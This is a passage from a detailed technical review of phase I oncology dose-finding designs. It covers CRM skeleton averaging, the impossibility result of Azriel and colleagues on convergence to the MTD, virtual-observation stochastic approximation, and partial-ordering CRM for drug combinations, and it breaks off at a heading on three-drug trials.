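Averaging would improve on a simple compromise if the weights moved quickly to the better skeletons. To check this, Yin and Yuan simulated 5,000 longer trials of 30 cohorts each in four of the scenarios and recorded the average weights after every cohort. In scenarios 1 to 3, the weights began to separate only after about four to eight cohorts. In scenario 1, the order was correct after about 15 cohorts, with skeleton 3 weighted most and skeleton 2 least, but the actual trial ends after 10. In scenario 5, the order was correct from the start.

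Yin and Yuan attribute the delay to the low risks at the first few doses, where DLTs are too rare to distinguish the skeletons. The dose rule adds to the delay, because a trial that starts at level 1 and goes up one level per cohort cannot reach level 7 before its seventh cohort. That leaves at most 12 patients for the top two doses. In scenario 1 the averaging design treated an average of 9.5 patients at those doses, and these patients provided most of the evidence about the relevant part of the curve.

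The weights also stop changing before any skeleton has most of the weight. In Yuan's slides, *Bayesian Model Averaging CRM in Phase I Clinical Trials*, a plot shows the average weights in scenario 1 over 90 patients. Each skeleton starts at 0.25, and the axis ends at about 0.4. The tie described above probably explains this, because once most patients receive the same dose, every skeleton fits their results equally well, and the weights stay close to the values they had when the trial settled on that dose.

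The weights are still of some use in trials of 30 patients. Yin and Yuan also tested a version that uses only the skeleton with the largest posterior weight. Over the eight scenarios, it found the MTD in 53 percent of trials, as often as averaging and 3 points more often than a skeleton picked at random. *Posterior maximization and averaging for Bayesian working model choice* (Daimon, Zohar and O'Quigley, 2011) also studied choosing a working model and averaging over several.

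A third version uses a rule called Occam's window to average only over skeletons whose weight is more than a fixed fraction of the largest weight. Excluded skeletons can return later if their weights recover. With the fraction set at 0.6, this version found the MTD in 54 percent of trials. In scenario 1 it chose the MTD in 54.5 percent of trials and level 8 in 28.6 percent, both slightly better than plain averaging.

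Yin and Yuan recommend plain averaging because the cutoff for Occam's window is subjective and selecting a single model is unreliable after only a few patients. Their results for the three versions are too similar to support a stronger preference.

Raising the standard deviation of the exponent's prior from 2 to 5 or 10 changed averaging's success rate in scenario 1 by less than half a point. But in *Robust EM Continual Reassessment Method in Oncology Dose Finding*, Yuan and Yin (2011) cautioned that averaged estimates may be sensitive to the priors at the start of a trial. They turned to likelihood-based selection and averaging, which avoid the arbitrary choice of a prior. Since all the models have one parameter, the usual selection criteria then pick the skeleton with the highest maximum likelihood. The skeletons still tie if all patients have received the same dose and both outcomes have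 occurred, because their maximum likelihoods are then equal.

### When every skeleton is wrong

Yin and Yuan define a skeleton's prior weight as the probability that the skeleton matches the true curve. In practice all the skeletons are probably wrong, and a posterior weight is then not the probability that its skeleton is true, though it is easy to misread as one.

With a great deal of data, the weight moves to the model that is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model predicts. If the true DLT risk at a dose is R and the model puts it at q, the divergence there is

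R log(R/q) + (1 − R) log((1 − R)/(1 − q)),

which is zero if q equals R and grows as they move apart. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the result for a finite list of models, provided that one of them is strictly closest, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a much more general version for random samples. A dose-finding trial is not a simple random sample, because earlier outcomes determine the later doses, but the same measure shows which skeleton the data favour. We compute the divergence at each dose and average it over the patients. Doses that nobody has received count for nothing.

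Averaging can favour a skeleton that fits the doses already given but is badly wrong about the next one. Suppose three doses have true risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 and the target is 0.30, so that level 2 is the MTD. Skeleton X is 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and skeleton Y is 0.10, 0.25, 0.60. The patients so far have been split evenly between levels 1 and 2. Skeleton X fits both doses perfectly with an exponent of 1. Skeleton Y fits best with an exponent of 1.08, which gives 0.083, 0.224 and 0.576, so it is slightly off at both doses and the weight moves to X. But the estimated risk at level 3 under X is exactly 0.30, so using X would mean recommending a dose with a true risk of 0.60. Using Y, which is nearly correct at level 3, would mean recommending level 2.

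While the weights are about equal, the averaged estimate for level 3 is 0.44 and the design stays at level 2. It switches to level 3 only once X has about two thirds of the weight. If both skeletons started with equal weight, reaching that point would take about 400 patients at the two lower doses, because the difference in fit is so small. Once the exponents have settled in this way, two DLTs in a single cohort of three patients at level 3 would multiply the odds in favour of Y by 2.2, more than cancelling the evidence from those 400 patients.

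In a trial of 30 patients, then, results from low doses are unlikely to shift the weight far towards any skeleton, whether it is right or wrong at higher doses. The averaged estimate for an untested dose is mostly a compromise between the investigators' initial guesses, and only patients treated at or near that dose can correct it.

A large weight also doesn't mean that a model is good. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) points out that a model may get a high posterior probability simply because the alternatives are worse. Toxicologists who average dose-response curves for chemicals can check for this. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* says that averaging performs well if at least one candidate fits well, and recommends comparing the best candidate with a full model that fits the observed average at every dose perfectly. A phase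 I trial could use the same check, but most doses are given to only three patients, so the check would detect only gross errors. It also can't test the curve at doses that nobody has received.

Yin and Yuan give no convergence theorem for averaging, but the funnelling condition still partly applies. Suppose a long trial has settled at a dose below the MTD whose true risk is R, and let θ be the target. Each skeleton's estimate at that dose matches R, and the skeleton favours escalation if its estimate for the next dose is below 2θ − R. If all the estimates are below this limit, so is any weighted average of them. The same argument works above the MTD and at the MTD itself. So if every skeleton meets the funnelling condition, a trial that averages over them can settle only at the MTD, whatever the weights. This doesn't rule out a trial that never settles. If only some skeletons meet the condition,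 the result can depend on the weights, which may stop changing before they favour the right skeletons.

### Two trials analysed again

Yin and Yuan also applied their method to the results of two finished trials. The first had tested erlotinib, a drug already approved for some adult cancers, in children with solid tumours. It had five doses and 19 assessable patients. Yin and Yuan set the target at 0.20 and used three skeletons, numbered from the highest guesses to the lowest: skeleton 1 (0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80), skeleton 2 (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) and skeleton 3 (0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20).

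All six designs, three using a single skeleton and three combining the skeletons, followed the same sequence of doses. None of the nine patients at 35, 50 and 65 mg/m² per day had a DLT, but one of six did at 85 mg/m² and two of four did at 110 mg/m². The designs differed only in the dose they finally selected. The design using only skeleton 1 selected 65 mg/m², and the other five selected 85 mg/m², as the original investigators had with the 3+3 rule.

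Yin and Yuan's estimates correspond to final exponents of about 2.89, 1.36 and 0.88. These give a risk at 85 mg/m² of 0.36 with skeleton 1 and 0.19 with each of the others, which explains the disagreement. The six patients treated at that dose had a DLT rate of 0.17, so 85 mg/m² is a sensible choice, but nobody knows the true risk. Yin and Yuan rightly conclude that a single skeleton can change the recommendation. The example doesn't show that averaging treats patients better, because each patient would have received the same dose under all six designs.

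While no patient had a DLT, the weight on skeleton 1 kept falling, because that skeleton puts the probability of a DLT at the lowest dose at 0.20. Occam's window excluded skeleton 1 after the second cohort and readmitted it after the DLTs at the end. The version that uses a single skeleton switched from skeleton 3 to skeleton 2 after the first DLT.

The second trial was the prostate cancer trial of Mathew and colleagues, which had jumped from dose level 3 to level 6, which was far too toxic. Yin and Yuan's design would have gone to level 4 instead and then back to level 3. Yin and Yuan count this in favour of averaging, but their design moves only one level at a time, and the original skeleton would also have gone to level 4 under the same restriction.

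Software for the method later gained more safeguards of this kind. According to the release notes for MD Anderson Cancer Center's *CRM Suite*, the program no longer escalates from a dose whose observed DLT rate is above the target, whatever the averaged estimate is. It also normally requires at least three patients at a dose before recommending that dose as the MTD. The *CRM Suite User's Guide* (Norris, Venier and colleagues, 2018) advises a maximum sample size of at least three times the number of doses, well below the five or six patients per dose that Oron and Hoff suggest.

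### Different skeletons, same model

Averaging helps only if the skeletons describe different curves, and skeletons that look different may not. As in the six-dose example, raising every guess to the same positive power c leaves the family of curves unchanged, so the skeletons p_i and p_i^c are the same model. Yin and Yuan warn at the end of their paper that such skeletons are redundant, and they credit a referee with the point.

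It is easy to average over skeletons that look different but give the same model. For a target of 0.30, one doctor might propose 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, and another 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.59. The first doctor expects the MTD at level 3 and the second at level 2, but raising each value in the second list to the power 1.32 gives the first. Both lists come from Lee and Cheung's calibration method with a half-width of 0.05, and they differ only in the prior guess of the MTD. If a team calibrated one skeleton for each of five possible MTDs in this way, all five would give the same model.

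Two skeletons are equivalent if the ratio of the logarithms of their guesses is the same at every dose. For the lycopene trial's skeletons the ratios are 1.19, 1.43 and 1.76, so that trial averaged over two different shapes.

Equivalent skeletons can still give different results if each uses the same prior for its exponent, because the prior then favours different risks under each skeleton. Averaging over two such skeletons amounts to averaging over two priors for one curve. This can make a trial less dependent on an early guess about the MTD, but if the curve's shape is wrong, both versions have the same error.

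In 2017, Pan and Yuan used the idea of equivalence to propose a default set of skeletons. They defined a measure of how far two skeletons are from equivalent and extended Lee and Cheung's calibration from one skeleton to several. Their method searches for the set that gives the correct MTD most often on average, among sets whose skeletons differ enough from one another. They reported good results in simulations and released software so that investigators no longer have to invent several skeletons themselves. Designs for drug combinations use the same weighting to average over possible orderings of the doses by toxicity.

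Yin and Yuan's own results show why a default was still needed, although they had said that their method "eliminates the arbitrariness" of choosing a skeleton. In a test with six doses and a target of 0.40, they tried four sets of three skeletons on the same true curve, averaging over the three in each set. The share of trials that found the MTD ranged from 63.7 to 71.5 percent across the sets, so the arbitrary choice still affected the results, though it mattered less than before.

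Adding more skeletons helps less once there are a few. In scenario 5, the success rate was 33.2 percent with one skeleton, 37.6 percent with two, 42.0 percent with three, and between 41.8 and 42.9 percent with four to six. But the third skeleton was identical to the true curve in this scenario, which accounts for some of the gain from adding it. Yin and Yuan recommend three to five skeletons, and the recommendation in Yuan's slides is three.

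## What no design that settles on one dose can guarantee, 2010 to 2012

Calibrated skeletons, a second parameter and averaging are all attempts to improve the curve. In 2011, Azriel and colleagues showed that one kind of error remains whatever curve the trial uses, because it comes from giving all patients the same dose after some point.

Azriel and colleagues proved that no design settles on the MTD with probability one for every increasing dose-toxicity curve. They assumed only that risk rises with dose and that every true DLT rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and they allowed each patient's dose to depend in any way on earlier doses and outcomes. So for any design, there is at least one set of true rates for which the trial might never settle on the MTD, even with unlimited patients.

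Designs like the CRM always give the next patient the estimated MTD. If the doses can't settle on the MTD for every curve, the recommendations can't either, so the estimate of the MTD is not consistent in general. This holds whether the design uses a prior, maximum likelihood or no curve at all.

### Two curves that a trial may never tell apart

The proof compares two curves that differ at one dose only and have different MTDs. These rates are an example with a target of 0.30:

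| Dose level | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 (MTD) | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 (MTD) |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Suppose that some design settles on the MTD with probability one on both curves.

1. On curve 1 the design settles on level 2. There must then be some point, say the 20th patient, from which it has a positive probability of giving everyone level 2.
2. The first 19 patients can produce only a finite number of sequences of doses and outcomes. At least one of these sequences must occur with positive probability and leave the design with a positive probability of staying at level 2 forever.
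3. The same sequence can occur on curve 2. Only the results at level 3 have a different probability there, and it is never zero. Two DLTs in the first three patients at level 3, for example, have a probability of 37.5 percent on curve 1 and 20.9 percent on curve 2.
4. As long as the design stays at level 2, it gets results only from a dose with the same true rate on both curves. After this sequence it is therefore just as likely to stay there forever on curve 2 as on curve 1.

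But on curve 2, level 3 is the MTD, which contradicts the assumption. Treating more patients doesn't help, because their results make the estimate for level 2 more accurate but provide no information about level 3.

The proof doesn't give the probability of settling on the wrong dose, which may be small or large. In Cheung's example of a trial without a dose-toxicity curve, the chance of getting stuck below the MTD was at least 36 percent.

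### Why the CRM can still converge

The theorem is about all increasing curves, while the CRM's consistency proofs, including Azriel's of 2012, cover only some of them. The funnelling condition can never hold for both curves in a pair like the one above. The dose that the model recommends when fitted to a level's true rate depends only on that rate and the skeleton. If funnelling holds on curve 1, where level 2 is the MTD, the model fitted to level 2's rate recommends level 2. Level 2 has the same rate on curve 2, so the model recommends it there too, but it is not the MTD on that curve and funnelling fails.

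The skeleton, which the investigators choose before the first patient arrives, therefore determines on which of the two curves the design converges to the MTD. With the skeleton 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, whose half-width is 0.05, the CRM converges to the MTD on curve 2. On curve 1 no dose has a toxicity rate within 0.05 of the target, so the trial alternates between a dose that harms 15 percent of patients and one that harms half of them.

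The theorem implies that each design fails to converge on at least one increasing curve, though it may converge on many others. *Performance Measures in Dose-Finding Experiments* (Flournoy, Moler and Plo, 2020) describes the theorem in words that could mean that no adaptive design converges on any increasing curve, which would overstate it.

Azriel and colleagues add that a similar result holds for models with two or more parameters, because data from one dose can't determine all the parameters. O'Quigley had used the same fact to argue for one-parameter models, while Azriel and colleagues concluded that a trial should perhaps not settle on one dose. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a one-parameter model avoids the problem only by assuming how the risks at different doses are related.

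### Using both doses around the target

The MTD is either the highest dose with a true toxicity rate below the target or the next dose up, whichever has a rate closer to the target. The lower dose is closer if the average of the two rates is above the target. For levels 2 and 3, the average is 0.325 on curve 1, so level 2 is the MTD, and 0.235 on curve 2, so level 3 is the MTD.

Mukerjee (1981), in *A Stochastic Approximation by Observations on a Discrete Lattice Using Isotonic Regression*, had proposed a method for finding where a rising function crosses a given value when observations are possible only at fixed points. Azriel and colleagues adapted it to a short list of doses:

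1. After each pair of patients, the statistician estimates the risk at every dose from the observed DLT rates. If a higher dose has a lower observed rate than the dose below it, the two are pooled. This is isotonic regression, which assumes only that risk does not fall as the dose rises.
2. The design finds two neighbouring doses whose estimates are on either side of the target and gives one to each patient in the next pair. If all the estimates are below the target, both patients get the highest dose, and if all are above it, both get the lowest.
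3. The recommended MTD is whichever of the two doses has the estimate closer to the target.

For every increasing curve, the recommendation is correct from some point on with probability one. If the target lies strictly between the true rates of two adjacent doses, all patients after some point also get one of those two doses. The trial cannot keep returning to two doses that are both too toxic, because their observed rates would converge to the true ones, the lower dose's estimate would rise above the target, and the design would stop using that pair.

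The drawback is that half of the patients never get the MTD, however long the trial runs. On curve 1, half would get a dose with a 50 percent risk of toxicity.

Azriel and colleagues showed that the shares need not be equal, as long as both doses keep receiving patients. Their randomised design usually gives the estimated MTD, but the kth time the same two doses are on either side of the target, it gives the other one with probability 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so patients keep receiving the other dose, although only about 5 of the first 100 and 7 or 8 of the first 1,000 get it. If the probability were 1/k², the expected number of patients given the other dose would stay below two, and the trial could settle on the wrong dose.

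The randomised design also finds the MTD on every increasing curve. When the target lies strictly between the true rates of two neighbouring doses, the probability that the next patient gets the MTD approaches one. This is compatible with the theorem because the design never settles on one dose, so some later patient always gets the other.

Neither guarantee helps much in a trial of ordinary size. If 30 patients were split equally between levels 2 and 3, comparing the two observed rates would identify the MTD 70 percent of the time on curve 1 and 74 percent on curve 2. A better split would hardly help. Azriel and colleagues report in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) that three ways of dividing patients differ negligibly at practical sample sizes. On curve 1, the best split puts 42 percent of patients at level 2 and 58 percent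 at level 3, and an equal split increases the variance of the comparison by only 3 percent.

### How the designs compare in 50 patients

Azriel and colleagues tested the designs on two curves, each with six doses, and ran 10,000 trials for each combination of curve and target. The flat curve has true toxicity rates of 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.30, and the steep one has rates of 0.07, 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.84 and 0.98. The CRM used maximum likelihood and the skeleton from the 1990 paper.

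They also included an up-and-down design that Ivanova and colleagues had published in 2003. It raises the dose if the estimated rate at the current dose is below the target and none of the last few patients had a DLT, and lowers it if the estimate is above the target and at least one of them did. This design, too, finds the MTD on every increasing curve. The randomised design in the table starts by giving the estimated MTD with probability close to one half, and reaches 90 percent only after about 100 patients. It uses this schedule because the original 1/k rule did worse in small trials.

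In each cell, the first number is the percentage of trials that found the MTD after 50 patients, and the second is the percentage of patients treated at that dose.

| Curve and target | CRM | Mukerjee's design | Up-and-down | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0.20 | 26.9 / 21.4 | 34.1 / 23.9 | 33.2 / 24.6 | 33.4 / 24.0 |
| Flat, 0.22 | 26.3 / 21.6 | 32.5 / 26.9 | 30.1 / 21.8 | 31.7 / 26.3 |
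| Steep, 0.20 | 59.3 / 43.7 | 62.0 / 37.5 | 60.8 / 40.9 | 58.8 / 40.5 |
| Steep, 0.30 | 65.2 / 51.2 | 63.5 / 37.1 | 69.5 / 45.6 | 65.5 / 42.3 |

On the flat curve every design did badly, and the CRM did worst. Picking one of the six doses at random would be right 17 percent of the time. With a target of 0.20 and this skeleton, levels 4, 5 and 6 all nominate themselves, so even an endless CRM trial could settle on any of the three. (The preprint gives the MTDs on the flat curve as levels 3 and 4, but the rates it lists make them levels 4 and 5. One of the two must be a slip, so the flat-curve results are less certain.)

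With a target of 0.20, the steep curve meets the funnelling condition, and the CRM did almost as well as the best design. With a target of 0.30 the condition fails, because data from level 3 lead the CRM to recommend level 4, and data from level 4 lead it back to level 3. In a very long trial the CRM would keep alternating between them, with about 79 percent of patients at level 3, the MTD. After 50 patients this flaw had done little harm. The up-and-down design found the MTD in about four more trials out of every 100 than the CRM did, but the CRM treated about 26 of the 50 patients at the MTD, compared with 23 for up-and-down and 19 for Mukerjee's design.

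Consistency matters more in longer trials. As trials grew towards 500 patients, Mukerjee's design and up-and-down found the MTD most often, while the CRM did well only on the steep curve with a target of 0.20. Two curves and one uncalibrated skeleton are too few to rank the designs, but the results show that a design without a guarantee can still be better for patients in a small trial.

### Good intentions with the right curve

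Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011), in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, use "best intention" for designs that give each patient the dose currently believed to be best. They warn that such intentions "may pave the road to rather disastrous situations". Misspecification can't explain the failures in their simulations, because the fitted curve always had the correct form.

In the simplest case, the dose could be anything from −1 to 1, the response followed a straight line plus noise, and the best dose was 0. After each patient, the design re-estimated the line and gave the next patient the dose at which the estimated line reached the target. When trials started with only two patients, one at each end of the range, 1.9 percent were stuck at an end after 100 patients and 1.8 percent after 400. A bad early estimate of the slope can send patients to an end of the range, and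 repeating that dose provides little information to correct the estimate.

Starting with eight patients instead of two eliminated the problem. With yes-or-no outcomes, slightly under 1 percent of trials got stuck when they started with four patients, and none did when they started with 16. Fedorov and colleagues also found that limiting the possible values of the slope makes this method good at locating the target dose. The one-parameter CRM does something similar by fixing the relative spacing of the risks in advance. The warning is therefore justified for MTD trials, but the problem is manageable.

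Converging to a wrong dose is a much more serious problem in trials that look for the dose with the greatest benefit, such as the highest chance of a response without toxicity. In these trials, the benefit rises with dose and then falls. When trials started with three patients, about 11 percent got stuck at an end of the dose range, and the others converged to wrong doses in between. Increasing the sample from 100 to 400 patients reduced the standard deviation of the final doses only from 0.42 to 0.41. Fedorov and colleagues point out that investigators who see the doses converge may become confident in a wrong one.

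As an alternative, they propose choosing the dose at which the response is most uncertain, with a penalty for doses far from the estimated best one. No trial using this design got stuck when the response was continuous. With yes-or-no outcomes, the standard deviation fell from 0.12 with 100 patients to 0.06 with 400, compared with a fall from 0.38 to only 0.36 under the best-intention design. For trials with a fixed list of doses, they recommend adding some randomisation and avoiding long runs at one dose.

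### Virtual observations

Another repair starts from stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951. If x is the current dose, y the share of the ith cohort with a DLT, θ the target and b a positive constant, the next dose is

x − (y − θ) / (i × b).

The steps shrink as the trial goes on, and on a continuous scale the dose converges to the target under mild conditions. Most trials have only a few doses available, so they must round each new dose to the nearest level. Once the steps are smaller than half the gap between levels, rounding always returns the dose to its current level.

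Cheung gives an example with pairs of patients, a target of 0.20 and b = 0.2. The first pair, at level 1, has no DLT, so the dose rises to level 2. One of the next two patients has a DLT, and the formula gives 1.25, which rounds to level 1. Another pair without a DLT would raise the dose by only a third of a level, which rounds back to 1. Later steps are even smaller, so all remaining patients get level 1.

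In 2010 Cheung and Elkind proposed keeping the unrounded position, x*, and treating patients at the nearest level, x. They replace y with a virtual observation,

V = y + b × (x* − x),

which adjusts the outcome for the difference between the position and the dose the patients actually received. The position then moves by the same formula, with V in place of y. In the example it stays at 1.25 while patients get level 1, and one pair without a DLT moves it to 1.5, the border with level 2. Small steps now add up instead of disappearing.

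Cheung reports that this design converges to the MTD if the neighbouring doses have sufficiently different risks. For yes-or-no outcomes, we can work out how different the risks must be. Over the positions that round to level j, the average virtual observation ranges from R_j − b/2 to R_j + b/2, where R_j is the true DLT rate at that level. The position can settle there only if this range includes the target. The trial therefore converges to the MTD if the MTD is the only dose with a true rate within b/2 of the target. The same condition applies to an interval design or a calibrated skeleton with that half-width. Virtual observations fix the rounding problem, but the theorem still applies because the design settles on one dose.

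*A Review of Dose Finding Methods and Theory* (Cheung, 2015) notes that stochastic approximation is inefficient with yes-or-no outcomes in small samples. It is more useful when a dose-limiting toxicity is defined as a measurement, such as a biomarker level, exceeding a threshold, because the design can then use the measurement itself. For normally distributed measurements and cohorts of three, a design that used only the yes-or-no outcomes would need at least 24 percent more patients to reach the same precision in large samples.

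### The next patient and later patients

These repairs raise an ethical question, because most of them sometimes give a patient a dose other than the current best estimate. Shu and O'Quigley had called it unacceptable to optimize a trial for "anything other than the best estimated treatment for the next patient". O'Quigley and Conaway likewise hold that the goal of the whole study should also be the goal for each patient in it. Patients in a phase I trial are seriously ill, and better information mostly benefits others.

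Azriel and colleagues answered that it is "not obvious" that investigators should accept this rule, given the information lost by following it. A wrong recommendation can harm many patients in later trials or leave them undertreated. *A new function for drug combination dose finding trials* describes this as a conflict between individual and collective ethics.

The name "treatment versus experimentation" comes from *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I Cancer Trials* (Bartroff and Lai, 2010), which tried to balance the two by calculation. Its method chooses each dose for its expected effect on the whole trial, not only on the next patient. Cheung says the method reduced the total loss in simulations compared with designs that consider one patient at a time, but only in cases where the assumed curve was correct.

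How much the rule protects patients depends on the spacing of the doses. If the target risk is 30 percent and the doses on either side of it have risks of 25 and 34 percent, alternating between them does patients little harm, and early in a trial nobody knows which one is better. If the risks are 15 and 50 percent, as on curve 1, alternating is much harder to justify.

O'Quigley was more flexible than the rule suggests. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a version of the CRM that chooses at random between the doses whose estimated risks are just above and just below the target. They show that even with this randomization, a one-parameter model generally can't estimate both risks correctly, but that adding a second parameter for the difference between the two doses makes both estimates consistent.

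In a 2015 review, Cheung concluded that consistency is infeasible under the ethical constraints of phase I trials, and recommended a calibrated CRM as a middle ground. This conclusion assumes that every patient must get the dose estimated to be best. In *The role of minimal sets in dose finding studies*, Clertant and O'Quigley (2018) accept what they call the "impossibility theorem" and instead require information from a small set of doses. They report that their estimates of the MTD are consistent under completely general conditions, and that their method performs at least as well as others without making the trial less safe for patients.

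## Drug combinations and uncertain toxicity orderings, 2011 to 2025

All the results so far assume that investigators know which of two doses is riskier, even if they know neither risk. This is reasonable for one drug but not for two given together, and combination trials are common. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 465 trials in solid tumours sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019, 69 percent of which tested combinations.

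Suppose a trial has three doses of drug A and three of drug B, which makes nine combinations. Raising the dose of one drug while keeping the other fixed raises the risk, so A2B2 is riskier than both A1B2 and A2B1. But nobody knows in advance whether A2B1 is riskier than A1B2, because that depends on which drug does more harm. In order of increasing risk, A1B1 must come first and A3B3 last, and the known comparisons allow 42 orderings of the other seven combinations.

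In a drug-combination trial, the working model's toxicity guesses may rise too steeply or too gently, as with one drug, but they may also be in the wrong order. Changing the exponent can't correct the order, because raising all the guesses to the same positive power never changes which is larger.

### Choosing among several orderings

In 2011 Wages, Conaway and O'Quigley proposed the partial ordering CRM, which works as follows:

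1. The investigators list several candidate orderings and give each a prior probability, usually the same for all.
2. They choose one skeleton. Under each ordering, the lowest guess goes to the combination placed first, the next guess to the second, and so on.
3. After each cohort, the statistician fits a CRM under every ordering and computes the ordering's posterior probability, as in Bayesian model averaging.
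4. The design keeps only the ordering with the highest posterior probability. The next cohort gets the combination whose estimated risk under that ordering is closest to the target.

*Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* illustrates this with two doses of each drug and the skeleton 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40. Under one ordering, the guessed toxicity probability is 0.20 for A2B1 and 0.30 for A1B2, and the other ordering swaps them. The trial's statisticians found this example an efficient way to explain the method to clinicians.

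Larger grids have far too many orderings to list. A three-by-four grid of doses has 462, and a four-by-four grid has 24,024. In 2013 Wages and Conaway recommended using six, which run through the grid by rows, by columns or along its diagonals. These six became the convention, and *Design of a Phase I Drug Combination Study with Adaptive Allocation*, published in 2025, also selects among six orderings.

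### Six orderings that miss the middle

Chen and Mozgunov showed that the usual six can prevent the design from being consistent. One of their scenarios has a target of 0.30 and these true risks:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B2 | 0.25 | 0.30 (MTD) | 0.40 |
| B1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Only three combinations are safer than A2B2, so it ranks fourth in the true order of risk. It ranks fifth in all six usual orderings because each puts either A3B1 or A1B3 before it, and both are too toxic.

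The assumed ordering matters because, as with one drug, results at a combination whose true risk is above the target can lead the model to recommend only that combination or one earlier in the ordering. If A3B1's true risk is above the target and A3B1 is placed before A2B2, results at A3B1 can never move the trial on to A2B2, whatever the skeleton. A trial that treats patients at A2B2 early may still stay there, but many trials will never reach it.

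However, Chen and Mozgunov require only that the ordering put the MTD in its true position, with all the safer combinations before it and all the more toxic ones after it. The order within each group doesn't matter. In this scenario the safer combinations can be ordered in two ways and the more toxic ones in six, so 12 of the 42 orderings qualify. This fits a 2021 result by Saha, Fine and Ivanova. Chen and colleagues describe that result as showing that the CRM can converge even if the true risk does not always rise along the assumed order.

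Chen and Mozgunov then looked for a list of orderings that includes a qualifying one whatever the true risks are. For a three-by-three grid, the shortest such list also has six orderings. They simulated 60-patient trials in the scenario above. The usual six orderings led to the MTD in 15.1 percent of trials, the new six in 26.0 percent, and a benchmark in 26.1 percent. Choosing one of the nine combinations at random would succeed 11 percent of the time.

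The next table gives the percentage of trials that found the MTD in this scenario, number 5 of 19, and in three others where the new six orderings did worse than the usual six. The last column is for a list of three orderings chosen to suit these scenarios.

| Scenario | Usual six | New six | All 42 | Three chosen for the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.1 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 34.8 | 32.7 | 27.0 | 36.8 |
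| 7 | 19.3 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 27.4 | 22.2 | 26.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric mean of all 19 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Across all 19 scenarios, the six new orderings gained less than one percentage point, so their main benefit is avoiding a very bad result in one case. A list of orderings that must cover every possibility contains few that qualify for any particular possibility. The three chosen orderings did best on average, but only because Chen and Mozgunov knew the scenarios in advance.

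The skeleton mattered as much as the list of orderings. With a skeleton adjusted to make the design consistent, the usual six orderings found the MTD in scenario 5 slightly more often than the new six (25.0 versus 24.2 percent of trials), although the usual six can't be consistent in that scenario even with this skeleton. The adjusted skeleton also lowered the average success rate of all four lists by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. For a trial of 60 patients, then, checking consistency helps show where a design may fail, but it doesn't rank designs.

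### Why the true ordering may not be enough

The partial ordering CRM can fail even when its list of orderings includes the true one. In the simplest example from Chen and Mozgunov, the true risks are 0.10 at A1B1, 0.30 at A2B1, 0.40 at A1B2 and 0.50 at A2B2. The target is 0.30, so A2B1 is the MTD, and the skeleton is 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70. A CRM that uses only the correct ordering finds the MTD in practically every trial by 750 patients. The partial ordering CRM gives both possible orderings equal prior probability, and its success rate levels off at 80 percent after about 1,000 patients.

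Suppose a trial has treated most of its patients at A1B2, some at A1B1 and hardly any at the MTD. Both orderings can match the 40 percent DLT rate at A1B2. The correct ordering does so by raising an initial guess of 0.45 to the power 1.148, and the wrong one by raising 0.30 to the power 0.761. The choice between them therefore depends on the results at A1B1.

| Skeleton's guess for A1B1 | Estimate at A1B1, correct ordering | Estimate at A1B1, wrong ordering | True risk |
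|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.10 |

With the original guess of 0.05, the wrong ordering predicts the results at A1B1 almost perfectly, and the design selects it. This ordering estimates the risk at the MTD as 0.54, so the next patient gets A1B2 again. Treating more patients at A1B2 can't correct the choice, because both orderings fit the results there equally well. The trial can stay indefinitely at A1B2, which harms 40 percent of patients.

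Chen and Mozgunov's condition for the two-by-two grid rules this out. Let R_1 be the true risk at the lowest combination, and let q and q′ be the estimates for it under the correct and the wrong ordering. As long as few patients have received the MTD, the condition requires

R_1 log q + (1 − R_1) log(1 − q) ≥ R_1 log q′ + (1 − R_1) log(1 − q′).

Each side is the average log-likelihood of a patient at the lowest combination, so the correct ordering must predict the outcomes there at least as well as the wrong one. "Few" means that the fitted exponent is larger under the correct ordering than under the wrong one, as in the example. Both orderings must also have a prior probability above zero, and the CRM must converge under the correct ordering.

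The condition has to hold only while few patients have received the MTD, because selecting the correct ordering then sends more patients to the MTD, which in turn favors the correct ordering. Chen and Mozgunov prove that a larger share of patients at the MTD increases the correct ordering's lead, whatever the skeleton. If the MTD is the third-safest combination instead of the second-safest, the same comparison applies at the highest combination. If the MTD is the lowest or highest combination, both orderings already place it correctly, and the CRM has to converge under both.

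Raising the first guess from 0.05 to 0.12 is the smallest change that satisfies the condition in this example. The design then becomes consistent, but its success rate reaches 100 percent only at about 500,000 patients. The result confirms the explanation, but no trial could enroll enough patients to benefit from the change.

The same failure occurs on the larger grid. The list of all 42 orderings must include the true one, but with the original skeleton the success rate still levelled off at 65 to 75 percent in four of the nine scenarios with a single MTD. With the adjusted skeleton, the design converged in all nine. Including the exact true ordering is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, and investigators have to judge a candidate set by which combination the whole procedure ends up selecting.

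### Three drugs

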